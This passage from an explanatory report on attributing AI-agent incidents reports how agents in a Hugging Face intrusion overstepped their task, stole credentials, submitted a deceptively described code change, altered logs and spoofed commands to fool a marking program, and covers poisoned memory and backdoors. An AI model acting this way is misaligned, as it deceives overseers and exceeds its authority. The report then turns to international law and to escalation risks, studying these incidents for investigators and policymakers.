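3. If the harm stops, treat that document as the cause. Otherwise put it back and remove the next one.

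The researchers tried removing one item at a time in 25 attacks. In one, the harm did not reappear reliably, so the method could not be tested. It identified the planted document in 21 of the other 24, and it did not flag any document in 14 harmless cases. In the three failures, the model kept including patient identifiers without the planted document because it had picked them up from other medical text. Removing one item at a time can miss a cause when another is enough to produce the same harm. The researchers also adjusted their set-up over six rounds before the method met all their targets, so it needs a test on new cases.

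Investigators could apply the same approach to the four causes. If the harm stops when they remove the operator's order or planted text, they have good evidence of what prompted it. If it continues with a neutral prompt and a clean memory, the model or its tools are the more likely cause. Changing the model may also stop the harm, but this does not excuse the operator, since a more cautious model might have refused the same order.

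One repeat is rarely enough, because the same agent may make different choices each time. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 100 repeats is about 37% (0.99^100). Investigators would need about 300 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. A few harmless repeats therefore don't show that someone ordered the harmful action.

Nobody has published such a test for the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues could not run the experimental model that most of the agents used, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Even with the model, they would have had to recreate the shared message board and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, and run many agents at once. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it removes one of the best ways for investigators to test an explanation.

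### What the agents' reasoning showed about motive

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the motives that appeared in the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that marked the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
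| Obtaining shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Replacing or restarting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the marking program, and about 30 to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. But both motives concerned the test, which is good evidence that the agents were not acting for a thief or a spy.

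The transcripts also showed that the agents had not simply misunderstood their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", referring to Hugging Face's systems. In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, but most carried on. So the break-in was an accident from OpenAI's point of view, although the agents knowingly went outside their task.

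METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on separate scales for overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended) and deceptiveness (the steps it took to hide its actions). An agent can score highly on either without anyone having told it to do harm, but a hijacked agent might also hide its actions because its new instructions require it. The scales therefore describe an agent's behaviour without establishing its cause.

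### Altered logs and incomplete reasoning

Falsified logs alone are not evidence of a human attacker, although they would normally suggest that an intruder had something to hide. At least 20% of the OpenAI agents in the data showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% successfully disguised commands, apparently just to fool the marking program.

The disguise worked by interfering with the system that ran the agents' commands. In one test, an agent entered a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. A hidden program instead ran a different command, which printed "SPOOFTEST" without pausing, but the transcript still showed the original command. Wijk and colleagues could detect this because the output was obviously wrong and they could see the agent's earlier steps to set up the trick. A plausible output would have been harder to spot, so once an agent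 sets up such a trick, its transcript is no longer a reliable record of what it does.

Many agents also tried to edit or delete the log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The message board was less secure, because agents already had administrator access to the cluster that hosted it when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. A second copy on a system the agents could not reach would have shown whether they had.

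The agents made little effort to falsify their written reasoning, although it was in the same transcripts. Wijk and colleagues were not sure why, but suggested that the agents may have learned during training that marking programs don't read the reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, because doing so might teach them to write whatever earns a good mark. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning could behave differently. The reasoning can also leave out a cause without any attempt to deceive. In 6 of the 65 poisoned-memory cases, the agent included the prohibited identifier without mentioning the planted document that had led it to do so.

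AI tools that summarise long transcripts can introduce further errors. One agent in the Hugging Face attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change, which it described as "isolated diagnostics". The AI tool that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI tool then suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. Investigators who read only these summaries could have thought the agent's intentions were far more innocent than they were. People therefore need to read the original passages on which a finding of intent depends.

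### Training history

Investigators need training records to distinguish a deliberate backdoor from an unintended flaw, because both are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training. Repeated runs can show that the model misbehaves, but not whether anyone intended it to. If the misbehaviour appears only after a rare phrase unrelated to the task, somebody probably planted it. But models can also learn strange associations by accident, so investigators would want to know who added the relevant training data and what instructions they had. Whether the event can count as a control incident under the US agencies' definition also depends on whether the misbehaviour was deliberate.

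Investigators could test saved copies of the model from different stages of training to find when the behaviour appeared, then concentrate on the data and rewards used in that period. If an operator ran an open-weight model, a simpler check is to compare its files with the developer's published version. Any difference means someone has changed the files. If they match, the operator has not altered the model, but the developer or one of its employees could have planted a flaw before publication.

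METR wants outside researchers to investigate training after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its own inquiry into the Hugging Face attack excluded training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted each other's assignments, but the inquiry did not examine this. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that nobody ordered the attack, but they reveal much less about why the model was willing to carry it out.

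### Weighing incomplete evidence: an invented example

A government may have to decide how to respond before it has a transcript, let alone training records. It can combine weaker evidence using Bayes' rule. Investigators give each explanation a starting probability, then multiply it by how probable the new evidence would be if that explanation were true. They divide each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

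In this invented case, with made-up numbers, an intruder has deleted the customer records of a national gas supplier. The investigators consider three explanations: an AI agent acting without instructions, criminals, or a state. If someone hijacked an agent or planted a backdoor in it, the investigators count the attack as the work of whoever did so.

| Evidence | Likelihood if AI, criminals, state | Uninstructed AI | Criminals | State |
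|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The intruder worked at machine speed | 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| It used a rival state's known servers | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| The same servers, if others could plausibly be using them | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| A developer's log matches the intrusion | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

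The two server rows are alternative readings of the same evidence, and both start from the machine-speed row. The log row follows the second reading. Some rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

Machine speed may show that an agent did the work, but it is weak evidence of who was behind it, because criminals and states use agents too. For the uninstructed agent, the investigators multiply 0.20 by 0.9 to get 0.18. The results for criminals and the state are 0.225 and 0.135, so the total is 0.54, and the probability of an uninstructed agent rises from 0.20 to 0.18 divided by 0.54, or 0.33. Criminals are still the most likely explanation, and the odds between criminals and the state stay at five to three because both were equally likely to work at that speed.

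If the investigators think the rival state mostly keeps the servers to itself, the state seems to become the leading suspect, with a probability of 0.49. The chance that it was not responsible is still slightly more than half. A government told only the name of the leading suspect would miss this.

The investigators then learn that other people could plausibly be using the servers, as Turla did with Iranian ones. If the state was responsible, the chance of seeing those servers is still 0.6. But the servers are now almost as likely under the other explanations, so the probability that the state was responsible falls to 0.29. The investigators have to judge how likely the evidence would be if each of the other suspects were responsible, as well as whether it fits the state.

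Finally, a developer finds a log of one of its own test agents sending the same commands at the same times, with nothing in the agent's instructions, memory or the material it had read that told it to. The investigators judge that such a log would almost certainly turn up if the agent had acted without instruction, and very rarely otherwise. The log raises the probability of an uninstructed action to 0.96. Even under the first, more incriminating interpretation of the servers, it would have raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.85, so one record that is hard to explain any other way can outweigh several clues that fit every suspect.

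How much the log counts as evidence depends on how far investigators trust it. If they thought the state could get a false log into the developer's records, they might raise the probability of finding a matching log if the state was responsible from 0.02 to 0.4. The final probabilities would then be 0.71 for an uninstructed action and 0.27 for the state. Investigators should check the log against records that the developer does not control, such as the victim's own.

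The method can also mislead if investigators count the same clue twice. If one forger planted both a server address and a comment in the rival's language, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Nor can the method help with an explanation that nobody has listed, because a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

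## When does international law hold a state responsible for what an AI did?

A government may be almost certain whose AI agent did the damage and still have no legal claim against a state. To have one, it must show either that the act counts as the state's own or that the state failed in some duty. Most of the rules come from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is made up of lawyers the UN General Assembly elects to set out and develop international law. Courts and governments treat most of its articles as customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they accept them as binding, although the articles are not a treaty.

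Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. International law has no general ban on spying, so an agent that only copies a ministry's files may break no rule even if a foreign army runs it. Shutting down a power station is much more likely to be unlawful. States disagree about intrusions that do little damage. France says that a state's cyberattack on French systems violates French sovereignty, while Britain has denied that any separate rule of sovereignty forbids such intrusions.

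The articles contain no general requirement that the state intended harm, so whether intent matters depends on the obligation. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) suggests that the law is moving towards judging cyber operations by their effects, their causes and what a state could reasonably have foreseen. That approach would suit AI agents, whose behaviour may not reflect anyone's intentions, but the shift is a prediction and not yet a settled rule.

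The articles do not mention AI either. The simplest way to apply them is to treat an agent as a tool of the people who deploy it. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop, mainly about the law of war, which concluded that the existing rules still apply to cyber operations that use AI. Some participants were less sure because the technology is changing quickly. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds that the core legal issues are not new, but warns that autonomy makes unintended violations more likely.

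### Acts of the state's own bodies

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does counts as an act of the state. Armies, intelligence services, ministries and local police forces are all organs. A group without official status can also be one if it depends so completely on the state that it is merely the state's instrument. Article 5 extends this to companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, gives the example of private security firms that a government hires for national cyber defence.

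Under Article 7, the acts of officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders still count as the state's if the officials were acting in an official capacity. In 1914, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, then took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission later held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position and the means that came with it. If an intelligence officer robs a foreign bank from home for private gain, the robbery does not count as the state's act.

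Article 11 covers conduct that was not the state's at first but that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, could not establish that Iran's government had sent them. But Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, and the court ruled in 1980 that this had turned it into an act of the Iranian state. Praising an attack or benefiting from it is not enough, so a minister who welcomes the damage an AI agent has done to a rival does not make the agent's conduct an act of the state.

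### Private groups and the two tests of control

Article 8 applies to private people or groups who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions need not be detailed, so a state could be responsible if it gave a gang only a target and left the gang's agents to work out the rest. If the gang also attacked something else, that second attack would normally fall outside the instructions. But if the state controlled the operation as it took place, the second attack could still count as the state's, even if the gang had ignored a particular order.

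Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In the 1980s, the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for everything the contras did. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general. Holding it responsible for those abuses would have required proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

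The ICJ used the same test in its Bosnian Genocide judgment of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had supported these forces, but the court found no proof that it had ordered the massacre or had effective control over it. The court did hold that Serbia had broken its separate duty to do what it could to prevent genocide.

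The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. To meet this test, a state had to help plan and supervise the forces' military operations as well as fund and equip them, but it did not have to control each operation. The ICJ refused to adopt this test for state responsibility. The tribunal had been deciding different questions, namely whether the war was international and whether an individual was guilty.

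Most courts and lawyers prefer the stricter test, effective control, and the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have endorsed it for cyber operations. Supporters of overall control point out that a state can keep its dealings with hackers just below the effective control threshold and still get what it wants. Chen and colleagues think overall control might one day become a special rule for cyberspace, but that it is too early to say it has.

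The looser test, overall control, applies only to organised groups, and AI agents could make this limitation more important. A lone hacker with several hundred agents may do as much damage as a gang, but software does not become a member of an organisation by carrying out tasks. Even a supporter of overall control would probably have to apply the effective-control test to the hacker.

### The duty to stop harm from one's territory

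A state can also be responsible for failing to act when someone else does harm from its territory, under a duty known as due diligence. The classic case is Corfu Channel, which the ICJ decided in 1949. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The court did not establish who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

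Albania's control of the territory was not enough to prove that it knew. But the court recognised that a victim often cannot collect evidence inside another country, so it allowed Britain to rely more heavily on inference, provided the facts left no room for reasonable doubt. This is also relevant to cyberattacks, because the best evidence may be on a server the victim has no right to search.

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide that legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, applies the duty of due diligence to computer networks. Under the manual, a state must take all feasible measures to end a cyber operation from its territory if it knows, or should know, that the operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for that state. Most of the experts did not think states had to monitor their networks or take general precautions in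 advance. The manual is not binding, and governments disagree about this duty. France, Germany and Japan accept due diligence as a legal obligation in cyberspace, whereas Britain and New Zealand have said that no such rule has yet become binding.

AI agents raise the question of whether the duty should start earlier. According to an article on Just Security, a website about law and security, states "arguably" have to guard against both malfunction and misuse when they let companies develop or deploy agents on their territory. *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones* (2026), in the Peruvian journal *Agenda Internacional*, similarly argues that deciding whether a state is responsible, including for omissions, should involve examining the system's design, deployment and use. On this view, a government could be at fault for letting a company test dangerous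 agents without adequate containment, even though the Tallinn experts' narrower view would usually require it to know, or have good reason to know, about the harmful operation.

### Four invented cases

**A military agent exceeds its orders.** Suppose an army's cyber unit sends an AI agent only to copy a foreign port's files, but the agent shuts down the port's cranes. The shutdown is almost certainly attributable to the state, even if nobody ordered it. If the agent is a tool, the unit used it, and the unit is a state organ under Article 4. If a court treated the agent as something like a soldier, its disobedience would not matter under Article 7.

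The port's government would still have to identify the obligation that the shutdown broke. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs applies to coercion, which is difficult to do by accident. A claim based on sovereignty would not require proof of coercion, but some governments would reject it. If the cranes killed people or wrecked ships, the port's government might also argue that the shutdown was a use of force.

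The sending state might plead force majeure under Article 23, which excuses a breach if an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it impossible to comply. The plea fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk. After the intrusions of 2026, an army would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent going beyond its task. It would have a better argument if an outsider hijacked a well-protected agent.

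**A company's test agent breaks into a foreign ministry.** Nobody at the company told it to, just as nobody is known to have told OpenAI's agent to enter the Medicare portal. The act is not attributable to the company's home state, because a company's nationality does not make it a state organ. A government contract does not make the act attributable either, unless the company was exercising governmental authority or the government instructed, directed or controlled the break-in itself.

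The case is harder if the government had paid the company to test the agent on the government's own network, and the agent crossed into the foreign ministry's. A state that gives private people lawful instructions is not generally responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. But lawyers would ask whether the intrusion was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it, and they could reasonably disagree if the agent had used a shared login to move from one network to the other.

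The company's government could still breach its duty of due diligence. If the ministry reported that the intrusion was continuing and the company's government did nothing, that government would be in a weak position. If the agent had stopped before any official knew about it, the ministry would have little basis for a complaint under the Tallinn approach. The ministry's government would then have to rely on the broader duty to regulate agents in advance, or pursue the company in the ordinary courts.

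**A state tolerates a criminal group that uses AI agents.** The group attacks hospitals abroad, and the state's police do not stop it. The state is then a sponsor, but sheltering or tolerating hackers does not make their acts the state's under Article 8. According to Chen and colleagues, even providing funds or tools is not enough. Under the effective-control test, the victims would need evidence that officials controlled the attacks on the hospitals. Under the overall-control test, they would need to show that officials helped organise or plan the group's activities.

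Due diligence is a more realistic basis for a claim. The victims' government could send the sheltering state the addresses of the servers and ask it to shut them down. If the state refused without good reason, it would struggle to deny that it knew about them, although it might say that it lacked the technical means to act. Chatham House (2026), the British international affairs institute, lists both attribution and due diligence among the rules relevant to hackers who act as proxies, but warns that the law has "important limitations" in constraining and punishing them. One limitation is that the state would be responsible only for failing to stop the attacks, so it might owe less than if it had carried them out.

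If an agent running on an open-weight model wipes a bank's records from a rented server, and nobody can identify who ran it because the customer gave a false name, no state is responsible for the attack on that evidence alone. The country where the developer published the model did not commit the attack, and its government probably could not have stopped this particular use. A lawyer who favours a broad duty of prevention might argue that the government should have regulated the model's release, but the link to the damage would be remote.

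According to states that accept due diligence, the country hosting the server must act once it knows that the attack is continuing. Some writers have proposed that this country should also have to prove it was not behind the attack, because it can inspect the server more easily. Chen and colleagues found no such rule in existing law. UN experts warned in 2015 that the origin of an operation may not be enough to attribute it to a state.

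### What a mistaken victim risks

A victim state does not legally have to prove anything before it responds in a lawful but unfriendly way, such as by expelling diplomats. For stronger responses, it may have to prove both who was responsible and that they broke the law.

| Response | Must a state be responsible for a wrong? | What the victim risks if it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid | No | Worse relations, but usually no breach of law |
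| A countermeasure | Yes, the state against which the victim acts | The countermeasure becomes a wrongful act itself |
| Force in self-defence | There must be an armed attack, and the ICJ has required proof of who carried it out | An unlawful use of force |
| Action out of necessity | No | A wrongful act, if the danger was not real or there was another way to avert it |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a trade agreement or disabling a government's servers, that a state takes in response to another state's breach. Article 22 excuses countermeasures, but they must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state stop or repair the damage, not to punish it. Normally the victim must first demand that the other state comply and must offer to negotiate.

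That state must also have actually committed a breach. Suppose a government disables a rival's military servers because it believes the rival attacked its banks, and the attacker turns out to be a company's test agent. The government's honest belief does not excuse its response. If the rival knew about the attack and failed to stop it, the government might rely on that failure instead, but only if due diligence is binding and the response is proportionate to the failure.

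How much proof a government needs before taking a countermeasure is disputed. International courts use several standards, ranging from "more likely than not" to "beyond reasonable doubt". The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave accusations such as genocide. In the invented attack on the gas supplier, the 0.49 probability that the rival state was responsible would not meet even the "more likely than not" standard.

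The prevailing view is that the standard of evidence should rise with the severity of the response. The Chinese and European lawyers in Chen and colleagues disagree about whether any standard applies outside court. The Chinese team thinks a state needs evidence above some threshold before it acts, although nobody has defined the threshold clearly. The European team says that international law sets no specific standard outside court, and that a state which responds takes the risk of being wrong. On the European view, a government with weak evidence could respond lawfully if its guess turned out to be right.

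They also disagree about evidence that a government obtained by unlawfully hacking another country's computers. The Chinese team argues that a government should not base accusations or countermeasures on it. The European team would allow this if the attribution is correct, but would still hold the government responsible for the hacking. The ICJ took a similar approach in Corfu Channel, where it condemned Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters but used the evidence Britain found there.

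Self-defence carries the greatest risk. The UN Charter allows it after an armed attack, and most governments accept that a cyber operation could count as one if its effects were comparable to those of a physical attack. In October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker, near Kuwait. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. It attacked other platforms in April 1988, after the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine.

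In its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, the ICJ held that the United States had to prove Iran's responsibility and had not done so. The evidence about the mine included serial numbers on other mines in the area, which matched those of known Iranian mines. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A match between an attacker's servers and those a state has used before is similar but probably weaker evidence, as the Turla case showed. The court also found that attacking the platforms had not been necessary, but it rejected Iran's claim for compensation because the attacks had not breached the treaty provision on which the claim depended.

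Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a state that uses force. The UN Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which could mean that a mistaken belief is never enough. But after a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, the United States suggested that a mistake about the facts might excuse it from legal responsibility, and several other governments seemed to agree. The Tallinn experts would judge a state by the information it had at the time. The argument for excusing mistakes seems strongest when a commander has seconds to decide, and much weaker when a government has days to investigate an attack that has already ended.

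### Acting against an unidentified source

Under Article 25, necessity can excuse a victim state's actions even when it does not know who is responsible. The excuse depends on the danger, so the victim need not show that any state has done wrong. In 1967, the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Britain gave no legal justification at the time, but lawyers have since treated the case as an example of necessity.

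Germany's 2021 position paper on cyberspace accepts that necessity may sometimes allow a state to act against a cyber operation when it could not use countermeasures or self-defence. Suppose that agents of unknown origin are shutting down a country's hospitals from a rented server abroad. Its government could lawfully disable the server if all these conditions were met:

- The attack posed a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest. Patients' lives would qualify, but stolen e-mails probably would not.
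- Disabling the server was the only way to avert the danger. The government could not use this excuse if it could block the traffic at home or if the host country was about to shut the server down.
- The action did not seriously harm an essential interest of the host country or other states. If the same machine controlled a foreign city's water supply, the action would probably be unlawful.
- The government had not itself contributed substantially to the situation.

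The danger must be real, and the government is not the only judge of that. The ICJ said so in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers justified abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. The government would therefore need good evidence that the server was part of the attack, but would not need to know who had rented it. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, so the government could not use it to justify bombing the data centre.

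The excuse lasts only as long as the danger, and Article 27 leaves open whether the government must compensate others for the damage, including the server's owner, who may have had nothing to do with the attack.

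## How could a wrong attribution turn an AI accident into a conflict between states?

A government that retaliates against the wrong country risks being attacked in return, a more immediate danger than later losing a case in court. No war is known to have started because a government mistook an AI accident for an attack, so the evidence comes from exercises in which officials act out a crisis, government responses to real cyberattacks, and mathematical models of blame.

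### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Over two months from spring 2025, the American research organisation RAND ran a two-hour exercise four times, using the same imaginary crisis but different players (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

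The 50 participants were seven current or former principals, ten other current or former officials, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

The players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody could tell them who was responsible.

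All four groups argued about who was responsible, particularly whether China was involved. If it was China, the players saw an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread. They thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

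The two responses that conflicted most were confronting China and working with it. A government would want Chinese help against either terrorists or a rogue agent, so it could begin cooperating with Beijing before knowing which it faced. The players' most urgent question was therefore whether China was responsible. Ruling China out would have removed the main obstacle to cooperation, even if investigators could not yet name the culprit.

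A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital, but a real government that had spent the week mobilising against China would have had difficulty securing it.

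The players listed what they wished the United States had built beforehand:

| Capability | What the players wanted it for |
|---|---|
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Finding out whose agent it was, and whether the attack was accidental or intentional |
| Targeted shutdowns, arranged with manufacturers | Stopping the riskiest vehicles, robots and infrastructure without switching everything off |
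| Flexible ways to deter other states | Discouraging China and others from exploiting the crisis |
| Means of attacking a rogue agent | Options from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics |
| Secure communications | Coordinating a response if the agent had compromised ordinary networks |
| Backup systems | Restoring finance, food supply and health care |
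| A back channel to China | Discussing the risk of a rogue agent in advance, and coordinating if one appeared |

The players suggested three no-regret measures: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But isolating a data centre cuts off its customers, and a rival might interpret a sudden effort to protect military communications as preparation for war. The players also did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or whether the government could carry out a large shutdown.

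Four guided discussions can show what information experienced people ask for in such a crisis and which decisions depend on it, but not how often a real government would blame China. RAND's analysts identified the main issues from notes and did not report how many players favoured each response. The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, which may have made them quicker to suspect a rogue agent than a real cabinet would be.

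In RAND's game, players learned for certain who was responsible after a week because the script told them. The FAA took eighteen days to give Congress a preliminary finding on the ground stop of 13 November 2026, even though no attacker was trying to mislead it. Every player took an American role, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would respond to a false accusation. RAND planned further runs in which players might be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would test whether faster attribution changes decisions.

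### Other exercises: doubt slows the response

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three war games to test how American policymakers would respond to a deadly cyberattack by a foreign state. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri report on the games in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*. At the end of each game, the organisers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

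| Suspect | The attack | Deaths | Evidence about the attacker | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts in major cities, as Russia renewed its war in Ukraine | A few, indirectly | Two security companies disagreed, and intelligence agencies had no assessment | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago, during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low confidence | 9 of 11 |
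| Iran | The breach of the Hoover Dam, after a peace deal between Israel and Saudi Arabia | Thousands | High confidence | All but one (89%) |

Doubt slowed the players down in the Russian and Chinese games. One said they wanted to impose costs but were "not sure who to impose costs against". In the Russian game, some players were willing to accuse Moscow at once, while others thought there was little they could do that day and doubted that allies would support the use of force on the evidence they had. In the Iranian game, where the evidence was strong and thousands had died, players immediately called for military strikes.

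Harding and colleagues treat the confusion as a weakness that an attacker can exploit. This is reasonable for their scenarios, because the suspected state was always guilty. If an AI company's test agent had caused the blackouts, the players who held back would have prevented a disaster. Yet six of the ten players in that game thought the country was at war, even though few people had died and the experts disagreed about who was responsible, so doubt may delay a confrontation without preventing it.

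Another worry is that most players in all three games, when asked, said that the attacker's intent did not matter. One player in the Chinese game argued that anybody who adds lye to drinking water knows that people will die. That is a fair inference about a human hacker, but an intelligence service's AI agent might add the lye while its operators believed it was only copying files. A cabinet that ignored intent would treat that accident like a deliberate poisoning.

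Only 30 people played in the three games. The number of deaths, the strength of the rival and the quality of the evidence all varied from game to game, so we cannot tell how much of the restraint came from doubt and how much from fear of Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons. Harding and colleagues would like to run 30 to 40 more games to separate these causes.

Knowing the culprit does not guarantee a quick response either. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that RAND's European branch and its partners ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 participants, who played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials did not have to work out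 which state was behind the attacks, but they still spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed threshold for calling it a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when the loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Better attribution would not have solved that problem, because a government needs to have decided how it will respond as well as know who caused the harm.

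### How an accident could lead to conflict

Suppose the attack in RAND's scenario really happened, and the American government chose its response before anyone discovered the AI agents. The harm would be consistent with a Chinese operation, a terrorist attack or agents acting without instruction, and nobody would have claimed responsibility. Even a harmless test can look like the work of a hostile state. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that it had detected an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The attempt was a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to imitate a Russian attack.

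An existing rivalry then suggests a culprit. Suspicion fell on Iraq this way during Solar Sunrise in 1998, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). In the CSIS game about China, the crisis over Taiwan seemed to make players less likely to question who had poisoned Chicago's water. Rivalry is evidence, since a state in a dispute has more reason to attack. But AI agents can also go wrong at such times, and an accident during a crisis will probably look more like an attack than the same accident in a quiet year.

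Leaders also come under pressure to act. RAND's players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. CSIS's players worried about looking weak, and one thought Americans would need to see a physical response because nobody would notice a covert one. Earlier policy statements can add to this pressure. In 2018 the Trump administration declared that it might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In written testimony to Congress, Emily Harding of CSIS urged the government to announce that "cyberattacks are attacks" if they endanger life, health or safety. She was thinking especially of infrastructure attacks that could kill many people (Harding, 2026). Such a policy might deter a foreign government, but it cannot deter an AI agent that nobody instructed, and once people have died it makes waiting for evidence harder to defend.

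The government then retaliates. It might prefer a quiet cyberattack, but in the Russian game the players with cyber expertise warned that their options would take weeks to prepare. Ships, aircraft and sanctions may be available sooner. In RAND's scenario, the response players considered if China was responsible included a rapid mobilisation around Taiwan or in the South China Sea.

The Chinese government, however, knows that it did not carry out the attack. It sees American forces gathering near Taiwan in response, and it probably cannot see the evidence against it. Its denials prove little, because a guilty government would make them too. It may decide that the Americans have made an honest mistake. But if it fears that they have invented an excuse for war, it will prepare its own forces, and American analysts may take these preparations as confirmation that China planned the attack.

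A wrongly accused state cannot end such a crisis by stopping its attacks, because it is not carrying out any. If the agents do more damage after an American ultimatum, Washington may conclude that Beijing has defied it. RAND's scenario included similar attacks worldwide, so China might also have been a victim and suspected the United States. Each government could then retaliate against the other for the same accident.

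### Why governments have usually held back

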